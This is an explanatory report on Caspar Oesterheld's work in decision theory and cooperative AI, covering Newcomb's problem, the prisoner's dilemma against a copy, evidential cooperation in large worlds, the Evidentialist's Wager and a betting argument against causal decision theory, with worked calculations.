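# Caspar Oesterheld's research on decision theory and cooperation at Carnegie Mellon's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab

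## Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and Oesterheld's path through the lab

Caspar Oesterheld is a computer scientist who works on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and game theory, the study of choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer and was assistant director of Conitzer's lab there, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). He now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

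Most of Oesterheld's papers are about what an agent should do when others can predict it or reason as it does. Someone who picks soup over salad usually learns nothing about the rest of the world from that choice. But if somebody has already predicted the choice, or a copy of the person faces the same menu elsewhere, the choice is evidence of what was predicted or what the copy picks. The person cannot influence either of these, and philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should affect the choice.

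Much of Oesterheld's work explores what follows if it is. In a 2017 paper, he argues for cooperating with civilizations too distant ever to contact. His later work includes a betting argument against causal decision theory, tests of how language models reason about such cases, and game theory for AI agents that can read one another's code. All of this builds on two older puzzles, Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

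### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman stands before two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied her and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The predictor has now left, and nothing she does can change what is in the boxes.

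Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that has the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. Write *a* for an act, *s* for a possible state of the world (here, opaque box full or opaque box empty) and *u* for the payoff:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

The term P(s | a) is the probability of the state given the act. With a 99% accurate predictor the two values are:

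- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one box, by a wide margin.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Probabilities enter its calculation too, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts the difference, they may depend on the act only causally, not merely as evidence. When the states are ones that the act cannot influence, the formula becomes:

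U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

The condition "given *a*" has gone. Let *q* be the woman's probability, before she acts, that the opaque box is full:

- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more for every value of *q*. She does not need to estimate *q*, because the difference is the same whether the opaque box is full or empty.

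The predictor need not be anything like 99% accurate for the two theories to conflict. The statistician Radford Neal works out the threshold: Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes R for the accuracy and assumes it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT then favours one box when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A predictor that is right 50.05% of the time, barely better than a coin, sits exactly on the line. The threshold is so low because the million dwarfs the thousand. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, it would rise to 55%.

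The predictor's accuracy does need to hold once the woman takes into account everything she knows about herself. Neal illustrates this with a game-show story from the philosophical literature. A contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and that is all the predictor has asked her about. She knows that philosophy graduate students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. The story resembles Newcomb's problem, but given what she knows, her choice is no longer correlated with the box's contents, so she should take the $1,000 under both EDT and CDT.

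In this report, a "Newcomb-like problem" is any decision in which the agent's choice is correlated with something it does not cause, such as a prediction of that choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) has much the same definition, in which the action is evidence about the world beyond its causal effect.

The obvious objection to CDT is that its followers end up with less money. A reliable predictor leaves the opaque box empty for them, so they typically get $1,000 while one-boxers get a million. The usual reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person can hardly be blamed for facing a game rigged against her. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this reply because the predictor responds only to which boxes it expects the person to take, not to how she reasons, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. They also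 point out that a CDT agent would gladly sign a binding commitment to one-box before the prediction, since signing would cause the million to be there. CDT and EDT therefore agree that it is better to be a one-boxer before the prediction is made, but disagree about what to do afterward.

EDT also has a problem case, the smoking lesion. In this hypothetical case, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000. Under standard EDT, she should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining would do nothing to prevent cancer. Defenders of EDT can answer that she already feels the craving, so giving in to it is no further evidence of the lesion.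 This "tickle defence" gets the smoking case right, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the resulting version of EDT also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Under their own proposal, functional decision theory, the agent considers which output of her decision procedure would be best, and she both smokes and takes one box. To do this, she has to reason about what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output.

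Neal defends two-boxing. He argues that moderately accurate predictors are feasible, since they could exploit ordinary statistical differences between groups of people, and that common sense favours taking both boxes in such cases. But he thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts in detail. If the simulation is conscious, as functionalists about the mind would hold, a person deliberating cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Her choice might then cause the million to go into the box, so CDT itself recommends taking only one box. (The argument seems to need a simulated person who cares what the original receives, since the simulation collects nothing.) Neal calls this scenario fantastic, and for human beings it is, but one can often predict what a computer program will do by running it.

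Opinion on Newcomb's problem remains split. Nozick, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, found that his friends and students divided almost evenly, with each half thinking the other silly. In the 2020 survey of philosophers reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 31% accepted or leaned towards one box and 39% towards two. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one. Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein gathered the polls they could find in *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*. Philosophers, especially decision theorists, tended towards two boxes, while most other groups leaned modestly towards one. The specialists' majority is some evidence for taking two boxes, though they have argued for more than fifty years without settling the matter.

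### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The second puzzle, the prisoner's dilemma, replaces the predictor with a second player. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The report uses the payoffs below throughout, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
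| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. The outcome where only one player cooperates isn't one either, because the cooperator could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. So when the game is played once and the players can't enforce a deal, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would do better if both cooperated.

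Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, facing the same choice with the same information. You cannot communicate, and neither choice causes the other, but you both know that you will reason identically. EDT compares the payoffs you should expect given each act. Since the copy will choose as you do, you should expect 3 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect, so EDT recommends cooperation.

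CDT takes the copy's choice as fixed, though unknown. Let *q* be your probability that the copy cooperates:

- Cooperate: 3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q
- Defect: 5 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive whatever *q* is. Both copies follow CDT, both defect, and each gets 1.

EDT's answer is not a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing strategy while the other's strategy stayed fixed. But in any situation you could actually face, an exact copy's strategy would match yours, so it would not stay fixed if you changed your own. A causal decision theorist will say that the equilibrium test is still the right one, because your choice has no influence on the copy's. The same disagreement divides the two theories in Newcomb's problem.

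Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher David Lewis with showing in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Their version pays each player $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation and $1,000 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the full box, and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does.

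With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players' choices have to match much more reliably before EDT recommends cooperation. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *r*, whichever choice you make. Cooperating is then worth 3*r*, and defecting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is worth more only when *r* exceeds 5/7, about 71%. Two people who vaguely resemble each other may well fall short of that, while two instances of the same program, given the same input, may come very close to 100%.

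Neal denies that the link to Newcomb's problem supports cooperation. He holds that players should defect in the prisoner's dilemma under the usual assumptions, just as people should take both boxes in realistic Newcomb cases. He therefore disagrees with EDT on principle, and no degree of correlation short of actual simulation would change that.

Oesterheld's interest in the game is partly practical. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), he described the central problem of "cooperative AI", the field in which he places most of his work. Two parties, such as companies or governments, each build an AI system, and the systems then interact in a situation that allows for both cooperation and conflict. Making the systems more capable does not obviously help because, as Oesterheld pointed out, every player in a bad equilibrium responds perfectly to the others and the outcome is still bad. An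 agent trained to respond well to its surroundings can therefore do so very well and still end up in a bad equilibrium.

Filan objected that in real life people talk, or set up ways to enforce a deal. Oesterheld mostly agreed, but replied that enforcement tends to turn a game with one equilibrium into a game with many. The natural equilibrium to aim for is obvious in a symmetric game like the prisoner's dilemma, but in asymmetric games different players prefer different equilibria, and someone still has to choose among them.

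### From the Foundational Research Institute to Redwood Research

Oesterheld took up these questions before starting his doctorate. According to its *Team* page, he was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, from 2016 until 2018. CLR was then called the Foundational Research Institute. The 2017 paper on distant civilizations dates from this period.

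He then went to Duke University to study with Conitzer. His speaker page on Underline, a site for conference talks, lists Duke as his affiliation for *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, which he wrote with Conitzer. Conitzer, who had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and had taught at Duke since 2006, returned to Carnegie Mellon in the autumn of 2022 to found FOCAL, and Oesterheld continued his doctorate there.

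Two gifts paid for the new lab. The Center for Emerging Risk Research in Basel gave $3 million and the Cooperative AI Foundation in London gave $500,000, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. The smaller gift was the foundation's first major grant. The foundation dates it from 2021 to 2025, so the money was expected before Conitzer moved.

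CAIF's *Announcements*, from the same foundation, described the lab's goal as game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer argues that new theory is needed because designers can make AI agents fundamentally unlike human ones. This opens new ways to avoid tragedies like mutual defection, but it also makes researchers' intuitions about games and decisions less reliable. By October 2023, when Filan interviewed him, Oesterheld was both a doctoral student and the lab's assistant director.

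He has since finished the doctorate. His profile at MATS, an AI safety mentoring programme, lists him as a member of technical staff at Redwood Research (*Caspar Oesterheld*). There he works on what he and his colleagues call conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions where nobody can check the answer and progress has to come from argument. He still works on decision theory. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) test language models partly on questions about predictors and near-copies, most of which Oesterheld wrote. Conitzer still leads FOCAL. The title slide of his late 2026 talk, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, lists a second affiliation beside FOCAL, Conceptual Research on Safe AI.

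## The 2017 argument for cooperating with distant civilizations

If EDT is right, two copies of one person have reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither can affect the other. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends this reasoning to civilizations so far away that no signal could ever pass between us and them. Some of their inhabitants probably think about such problems much as we do but want different things. If we help advance their goals, he argues, that is evidence that they help advance ours, and everyone can end up better off.

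Oesterheld had the idea after a conversation with the researcher Lukas Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse. He called it "multiverse-wide superrationality", but it is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

### Hofstadter's superrationality

Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who reason alike should choose as if choosing for all of them. Oesterheld explains it with a game adapted from a 1983 Hofstadter article. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, while answering D gives the player $5. Whatever the others do, D leaves her $5 richer than C would. But if all twenty answer C they get $38 each, compared with $5 each if they all answer D.

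Hofstadter adds in the letter that he picked the players because they think alike about odd problems like this one. A player who believes this should expect more Cs from the others if she answers C than if she answers D. If her answer is correlated strongly enough with theirs, EDT recommends answering C.

Most of Hofstadter's real players didn't reason this way. When he ran a version with friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. One of the six said he cooperated because he didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

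Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between people on Earth. Suppose a postal worker with a nearly flawless record of predictions tells a player, before she posts her card, that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice is then almost no evidence of theirs, so she loses her reason to cooperate. People usually have evidence like this about one another. They are also fairly few and meet repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and punish defection. By contrast, there may be enormous numbers of distant civilizations, and we have no reports of what any of them chose and no ordinary way to strike a deal with them.

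### The premises

The argument needs a very large universe. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" loosely, for any physics that implies enough agents, including a single universe that is infinite in space. The cosmologist Max Tegmark, whom he cites, called that the simplest and most popular model in 2003. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics would also do, as would a universe that expands and collapses forever. Even someone who gives a large universe only 50% has some reason to act as though it exists, because her choice matters much more if it does. (This doesn't work for people who care about average welfare, since they have most influence in a small universe.)

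The argument also requires that the universe contain agents who reason as we do but value other things. If everyone with the right decision theory ended up with the same values, there would be nobody to trade with. Oesterheld argues that a decision theory is about how to reach one's goals, whatever they are. A group of sadists whose prize was hours of torture would have the same reason to cooperate in Hofstadter's game as anyone else. He also points to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter but have very different values. He grants that values and ways of deciding may be correlated in practice, but thinks the correlation is very unlikely to be strong enough to matter much, a view that later critics dispute.

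The argument also requires our choice to be evidence about theirs, though the correlation can be weak. Suppose 99.99% of agents are uncorrelated with us, but the rest still number a billion. If our cooperating is evidence that raises the probability of each of them cooperating by one percentage point, we should expect ten million extra cooperators. Oesterheld points out that if the billion decide mostly independently, a large number of extra cooperators is close to certain, so this is not a bet on a tiny chance of a huge payoff.

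We also have to care about what happens where they live, and they have to care about what happens here. Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, who are excellent decision theorists but care only about other Namuhs, none of whom could exist in our universe, so we can do nothing for them. More generally, others must be able to work out a cooperator's values and have the power to advance them, and there must be something to gain from trading. Two monarchs who each have a hundred tons of steel have no reason to trade if one wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples, because using steel for the other's goal would leave less for their own.

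The following case meets all the conditions. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little suffering left. She can do 1 unit of good by her own values, or 100 units by the values of agents elsewhere who also want art, science and happy societies. Another agent, who cares only about art and interesting things, lives in a world full of both, where many beings suffer and the agent could help them with little effort. If the two reason alike, helping with the other's goal gives each of them evidence that her own goal will be served too.

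The civilization we help doesn't have to be the one that helps us. In Oesterheld's "donation ladder", players stand in a long line, and each can either give $5 to the next player or take $2 for herself. Nobody can repay the player before her, but a player who doesn't know her position can reason that if she gives, the player before her probably gives too. Players also don't need to check afterward whether the others gave. In *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, Oesterheld compares this to playing against a copy, where it is enough to know beforehand that the copy reasons similarly.

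### The compromise and the practical advice

The agents still have to agree on what to aim for. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximize the same weighted sum of the cooperators' utility functions (a utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it). The weights shouldn't favour the agent choosing them. He imagines a player called Dennis who would like the rule to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But every other player has the same motive to exempt themselves, so if Dennis acts on it, he should expect them to do the same.

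Giving everyone equal weight isn't enough, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If one agent's utilities are multiplied by 100, she dominates the sum. If everybody's utilities are instead rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a millionaire paired with a beggar might spend half her resources on the beggar's wishes and get little back, leaving her worse off than with no compromise. Oesterheld therefore wants weights that give each participant the same expected gain, though he leaves open how to measure that gain.

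We know very little about alien values, so Oesterheld's advice is general. One suggestion is to promote cooperation between parties on Earth. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, the two players' payoffs total 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. If both players' values are common elsewhere in the universe, a bystander who accepts the argument judges the outcomes by these totals. She therefore has a reason to encourage cooperation, even if she would otherwise not care about either player.

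Oesterheld also recommends moral reflection, moral pluralism and concern for things that many civilizations might value, such as welfare, over loyalty to a particular nation. Campaigning for one's own moral priorities becomes much less worthwhile, since it is evidence that people with opposing priorities are campaigning elsewhere. He thinks the most important step may be to ensure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. They would be better than we are at working out what distant civilizations want, and could stop compromising if they discovered that there were none.

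### Are we correlated mainly with agents who share our values?

An example with invented numbers shows how much correlation the argument requires. Suppose there are two types of agent with different values, and N agents of each type. An agent who serves only her own values produces 10 units of value by her type's standards and none by the other type's. An agent who compromises produces 6 units by each type's standards.

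You are deciding whether to compromise. Suppose that your compromising is evidence that an extra share *s* of your own type and an extra share *t* of the other type do so as well. Each agent of your type who switches costs your values 4, because she now produces 6 for them instead of 10. Each agent of the other type who switches gains them 6. Leaving out the 4 that you give up yourself, which is negligible when N is large, your values change by:

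N × (6t − 4s)

This is positive only when *t* is more than two thirds of *s*. With a million agents of each type and both shares at 1%, your values gain 20,000. If both shares fall to 0.01%, the gain is 200. But if *s* stays at 1% and *t* falls to 0.5%, your values lose 10,000. So the argument can hold even when correlations are very weak, as long as your correlation with agents who have other values is not much weaker than your correlation with agents who share yours.

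DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, disputes this step of the argument. He sketches a model of decision-making in which we should plausibly expect to be much more correlated with agents who share our values than with those who don't. He doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide those of advanced superintelligences either. If he is right and *t* is, for example, a tenth of *s*, the compromise in the example is clearly a mistake.

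Some compromises would still be worth making even then. If a compromising agent produced 9.5 for each type instead of 6, she would give up only 0.5 of her own values, and *t* would only have to exceed a nineteenth of *s*. In general, when *t* is a tenth of *s*, an agent should help the other type only if she can do more than ten times as much for its values as she gives up in her own. The suffering reducer who can trade 1 for 100 should therefore still do it. But this falls far short of Oesterheld's proposal, under which she would weigh other cooperators' values impartially alongside her own.

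Oesterheld had considered a simpler version of the worry in 2017, that we are correlated only with near-copies of ourselves, who would mostly share our values. He answered that an agent with any values can follow EDT. This makes it plausible that *t* is above zero, but not that it is close to *s*. He also says that if you do something only because of a reason X, your choice is no evidence about what agents who don't care about X will do. So if you compromise because your particular values stand to gain a lot, you learn mostly about agents with similar values. He raises the possibility that cooperators would form clusters if correlations were especially strong among agents with the same values, but leaves it for further research.

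A better reply describes the choice more abstractly. Every agent, whatever her values and circumstances, can ask whether to commit to benefiting the pooled values of everyone who makes the same commitment. If agents do decide at that level, *s* and *t* could be nearly equal. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* addresses the closely related problem of what counts as an "analogous action" when agents face very different choices, and derives a formula for when two groups can make a deal that benefits both.

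I don't think the abstract description fully answers DiGiovanni, though. Agents who share your values can describe the choice the same way, and they also share many of your other reasons for and against compromising. I would therefore expect *s* to be larger than *t*, and the reply doesn't estimate how much larger.

Compromise also achieves less if we can hardly tell what distant agents want, because a compromising agent in the example then can't produce as much as 6 for the other type. Oesterheld discusses the objection that we will never be certain enough of how common any other value system is to act on it. He answers that we don't know how common our own values are either, and that some measures, such as getting future AIs to cooperate, don't require us to know anyone's values now. This seems right, but it leaves people today with few specific things to do.

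Oesterheld's former employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists DiGiovanni's post among its research. According to the center's *Overview*, ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

### Treutlein's bargaining model

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem among players who are unsure what the others want. Each player lives in a separate universe and has a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances. Write p(j | i) for the belief of a type-i player that any given other player is of type j, and u(j → i) for what a type-j player produces for type i's values. With *n* players, the expected utility of a type-i player is:

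EU(i) = u(i → i) + (n − 1) × Σ p(j | i) × u(j → i)

The first term is what the player does for its own values, and the sum over all types is what everyone else does for them. When *n* is large, the first term hardly matters. The formula adds up the players' contributions, which is right for someone who cares about total welfare but not for someone who cares about the average.

Under the model, compromise is worthwhile in the two-type example when 6 × p(other type) exceeds 4 × p(own type), the same two-thirds threshold as before. Treutlein argues that these probabilities can also reflect doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to us. In his terms, then, DiGiovanni's objection is that p(other type) should be low.

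How much a low value reduces the gains from cooperation depends on how quickly returns diminish. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types divide their resources between their own values and the other's, and utility grows with the square root of resources. Let *r* be the weight each type gives to the other, as a fraction of the weight it gives to its own. It follows that each should spend a share r² / (1 + r²) of its resources on the other's values, which multiplies everyone's expected utility by √(1 + r²). Each type gives away half its resources and gains 41% when *r* is 1, but gives away about 1% and gains about 0.5% when *r* is 0.1. So with square-root returns, DiGiovanni's objection would leave ECL valid but nearly irrelevant. With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly as *r* falls.

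Treutlein partly agrees with Oesterheld about which compromise to choose. He proves that the agents must all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. But he argues against setting the weights by rescaling utilities, since this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without a deal. Agents who can't communicate might each choose it because it stands out, which makes it what game theorists call a Schelling point.

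Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's "dependency equilibrium", because in a Nash equilibrium every player here just serves its own values. A dependency equilibrium is a joint belief about what everyone will do, under which each player's action has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies. Treutlein proves that any Pareto improvement on the Nash equilibrium, an outcome that makes some players better off and none worse off, also qualifies. The concept therefore allows cooperation but is little help in choosing between compromises.

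The model leaves two problems open. The Nash solution depends on the "no deal" outcome, which is unclear because nobody bargains. The compromise can also be unstable, because some group of players may do better by leaving it and cooperating only among themselves. Treutlein shows that sometimes no stable compromise improves on everyone serving their own values, since two players who cooperate can harm a third.

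### The Evidentialist's Wager

The argument assumes that evidence about distant agents should affect our choices, which causal decision theorists deny. Oesterheld can offer them a weaker version. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would commit to one-boxing if she could do so before the prediction was made. She would likewise commit now to cooperating with copies of herself made later. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, near-copies of her appear all the time. But her commitment can't affect civilizations that are already out of causal reach.

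William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder, Oesterheld, Carl Shulman and Treutlein go further in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021). They argue that an altruist who isn't sure whether CDT or EDT is correct should consider how much is at stake under each theory as well as how likely each is to be right. Under CDT, only the effects she causes are at stake, while under EDT, what correlated agents do for the things she cares about counts too. They conclude that if there are enough such agents, she should follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

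Here is an illustration, again with invented numbers. An act costs the altruist 1 unit of good. Each other agent who does the same adds half a unit, and her act is evidence that *n* more of them do it. CDT values the act at −1 and EDT at n/2 − 1. If her credence in EDT is *c*, the weighted value is:

c × (n/2 − 1) + (1 − c) × (−1) = c × n/2 − 1

This is positive when *n* is greater than 2/c. A credence of 1% requires more than 200 extra agents, and a credence of one in a million requires more than two million. The ten million in Oesterheld's earlier illustration is enough for both.

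The obvious worry is that the argument works for any credence above zero, however small, if there are enough agents. This resembles "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises such an enormous reward that you hand over your wallet even though you hardly believe him. Someone nearly certain of CDT may reasonably refuse to base their decision on the size of the universe.

Defenders of ECL can reply that near-certainty isn't justified. About a fifth of the decision theorists in the 2020 survey favoured one box, and a person who gives EDT a credence of 10% or 20% isn't betting on a remote possibility. I find this convincing for people with that much doubt about CDT, but it doesn't show that a tiny credence should be decisive. The calculation also assumes that a unit of good counts the same under both theories and that one should add up value across theories. Someone who thinks she should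 act on the theory she finds most likely can reject the wager. And if the number of correlated agents is infinite, the sums don't work without a further theory for comparing infinite amounts of good.

An altruist who accepts the wager may still have no reason to compromise with distant civilizations. Accepting the wager means she does what EDT recommends, and in the two-type example EDT recommends serving her own values whenever *t* is less than two thirds of *s*. In that case, a larger universe only increases the loss from compromising.

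## The case against causal decision theory, from a betting argument to tests of language models

*The Evidentialist's Wager* argues that causal decision theorists should hedge, but doesn't try to show that their theory is wrong. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) attacked the theory directly in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. Because two-boxers can blame their smaller winnings in Newcomb's problem on a rigged game, they looked for a case in which a follower of causal decision theory could decline to bet and lose nothing, but instead chooses a bet that loses money on average.

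### The adversarial offer

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy B1, only B2 contains money, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both do. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. The buyer has no way to randomize his choice.

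Whichever box he buys, there is a 25% chance that it contains the $3. His average result is:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT buyer makes this calculation and declines. A CDT buyer uses the probabilities he had before choosing, because his purchase can't change what is in the boxes. Let p0, p1 and p2 be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, B1 and B2. Then:

- P(money in B1) = p0 + p2
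- P(money in B2) = p0 + p1

The three probabilities sum to 1, so these two sum to 1 + p0, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it, expecting a profit of at least 50 cents. After paying, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller can still profit if she predicts the buyer's choice correctly 51% of the time instead of 75%, provided she puts in $2.02 instead of $3. The CDT buyer still values one of the boxes at $1.01 or more, while the seller pays out an average of 0.49 × $2.02, or about 99 cents, and keeps about a cent per sale. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

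In a second version, the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it and pays $0.20 to avoid it. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

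Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals like this, each acceptable to the agent but together guaranteeing a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that EDT can also be inconsistent over time. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would commit to one-boxing before looking but take both boxes after seeing the money. Her choice changes because she has learned what is in the boxes. The buyer learns nothing comparable between Monday and Tuesday, but he treats a choice differently when it is the one he is making now.

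### Can a causal decision theorist avoid the loss?

A buyer who picks a box by flipping a coin the seller can't predict finds the $3 half the time and makes 50 cents on average. But CDT never ranks flipping the coin above buying the box that looks best. At most it ranks them equally, so some CDT agents won't flip. The seller can also discourage flipping by watching the buyer and emptying both boxes if he uses a coin. Randomizing then causes a loss, so a CDT buyer picks a box without the coin, and the original argument applies again.

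The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a different objection in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He argues that the buyer shouldn't act on the probabilities he had before deliberating, and that the option he chooses should still look best when he chooses it. As the buyer leans towards B1, he becomes more confident that B1 is empty, so B2 looks better, and vice versa. He can't settle on declining either, since that would suggest that both boxes are full. On this version of CDT, he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes money on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

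Schwarz's reply works less well if the seller can foresee the outcome. He accepts that no choice is then stable, but suggests that declining is intuitively better than buying, and that the norms of rationality might not cover this case. Declining is the right answer, but the stability requirement doesn't support it, because a buyer who expects to decline would rather buy.

Neal also raises the possibility that nobody could set up the offer without simulating the buyer's thoughts. His argument concerns a related puzzle, "Newcomb insurance", in which a person chooses boxes and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Neal imagines a button that switches her tentative choice and a timer that makes the choice final at a moment she can't anticipate. Each time she settles on an option, she has a reason under CDT to press the button again. Her final choice depends on the exact timing of her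 presses, so reasoning this way amounts to randomizing, and a ban on randomizing would be a ban on using CDT. Neal says it would be interesting to see whether this also makes the adversarial offer impossible to set up, but he doesn't work it out.

He may be right that careful causal deliberation is too erratic to predict in human buyers. His view is harder to defend when the buyer is a deterministic program, because a seller who has the source code can run it and see what it does, however long it deliberates. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it unsatisfactory to say that such a program can't follow CDT.

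One could also repair CDT to handle the offer. One repair would have the buyer follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. This saves the 20 cents, but he still loses money on average when he faces only one decision. A more promising repair lets him hold several sets of probabilities at once, including one that makes B1 probably empty and another that makes B2 probably empty. If he judges each option by the set that is worst for it, he buys neither box. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is $1,000 better under every set.

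Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". It seems to refute the orthodox version, at least for agents that others can predict. But a two-boxer can accept the argument and remain a two-boxer by adopting the repair with several sets of probabilities.

### Could the agent be the predictor's simulation?

Neal's simulation argument for one-boxing under CDT becomes relevant if the seller predicts a program by running it. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how widely this argument applies. The "ex ante optimal policy" is the one that looks best before the problem begins, given how everyone else's behaviour depends on it. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is one-boxing.

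Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that she is the real chooser and that she is the simulation, and cares only about what the real one receives. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

A less accurate predictor complicates the probabilities. Suppose the predictor first flips a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and follows her choice, so it is right 75% of the time. The agent could be in any of three positions: real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. "Thirders" give each position a probability of 1/3. "Halfers" give heads a probability of 1/2 and split the other half between the two tails positions, so being simulated has a probability of 1/4.

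When the large prize is $1 million, thirders and halfers both one-box, but they differ when it is $2,500. Judged in advance, one-boxing is still better, with an average of $1,875 against $1,625. A thirder one-boxes, because a 1/3 chance of causing a $2,500 gain outweighs a 2/3 chance of giving up $1,000. A halfer puts those chances at 1/4 and 3/4, and so two-boxes. Here, an agent using CDT follows the best advance policy only if it reasons as a thirder.

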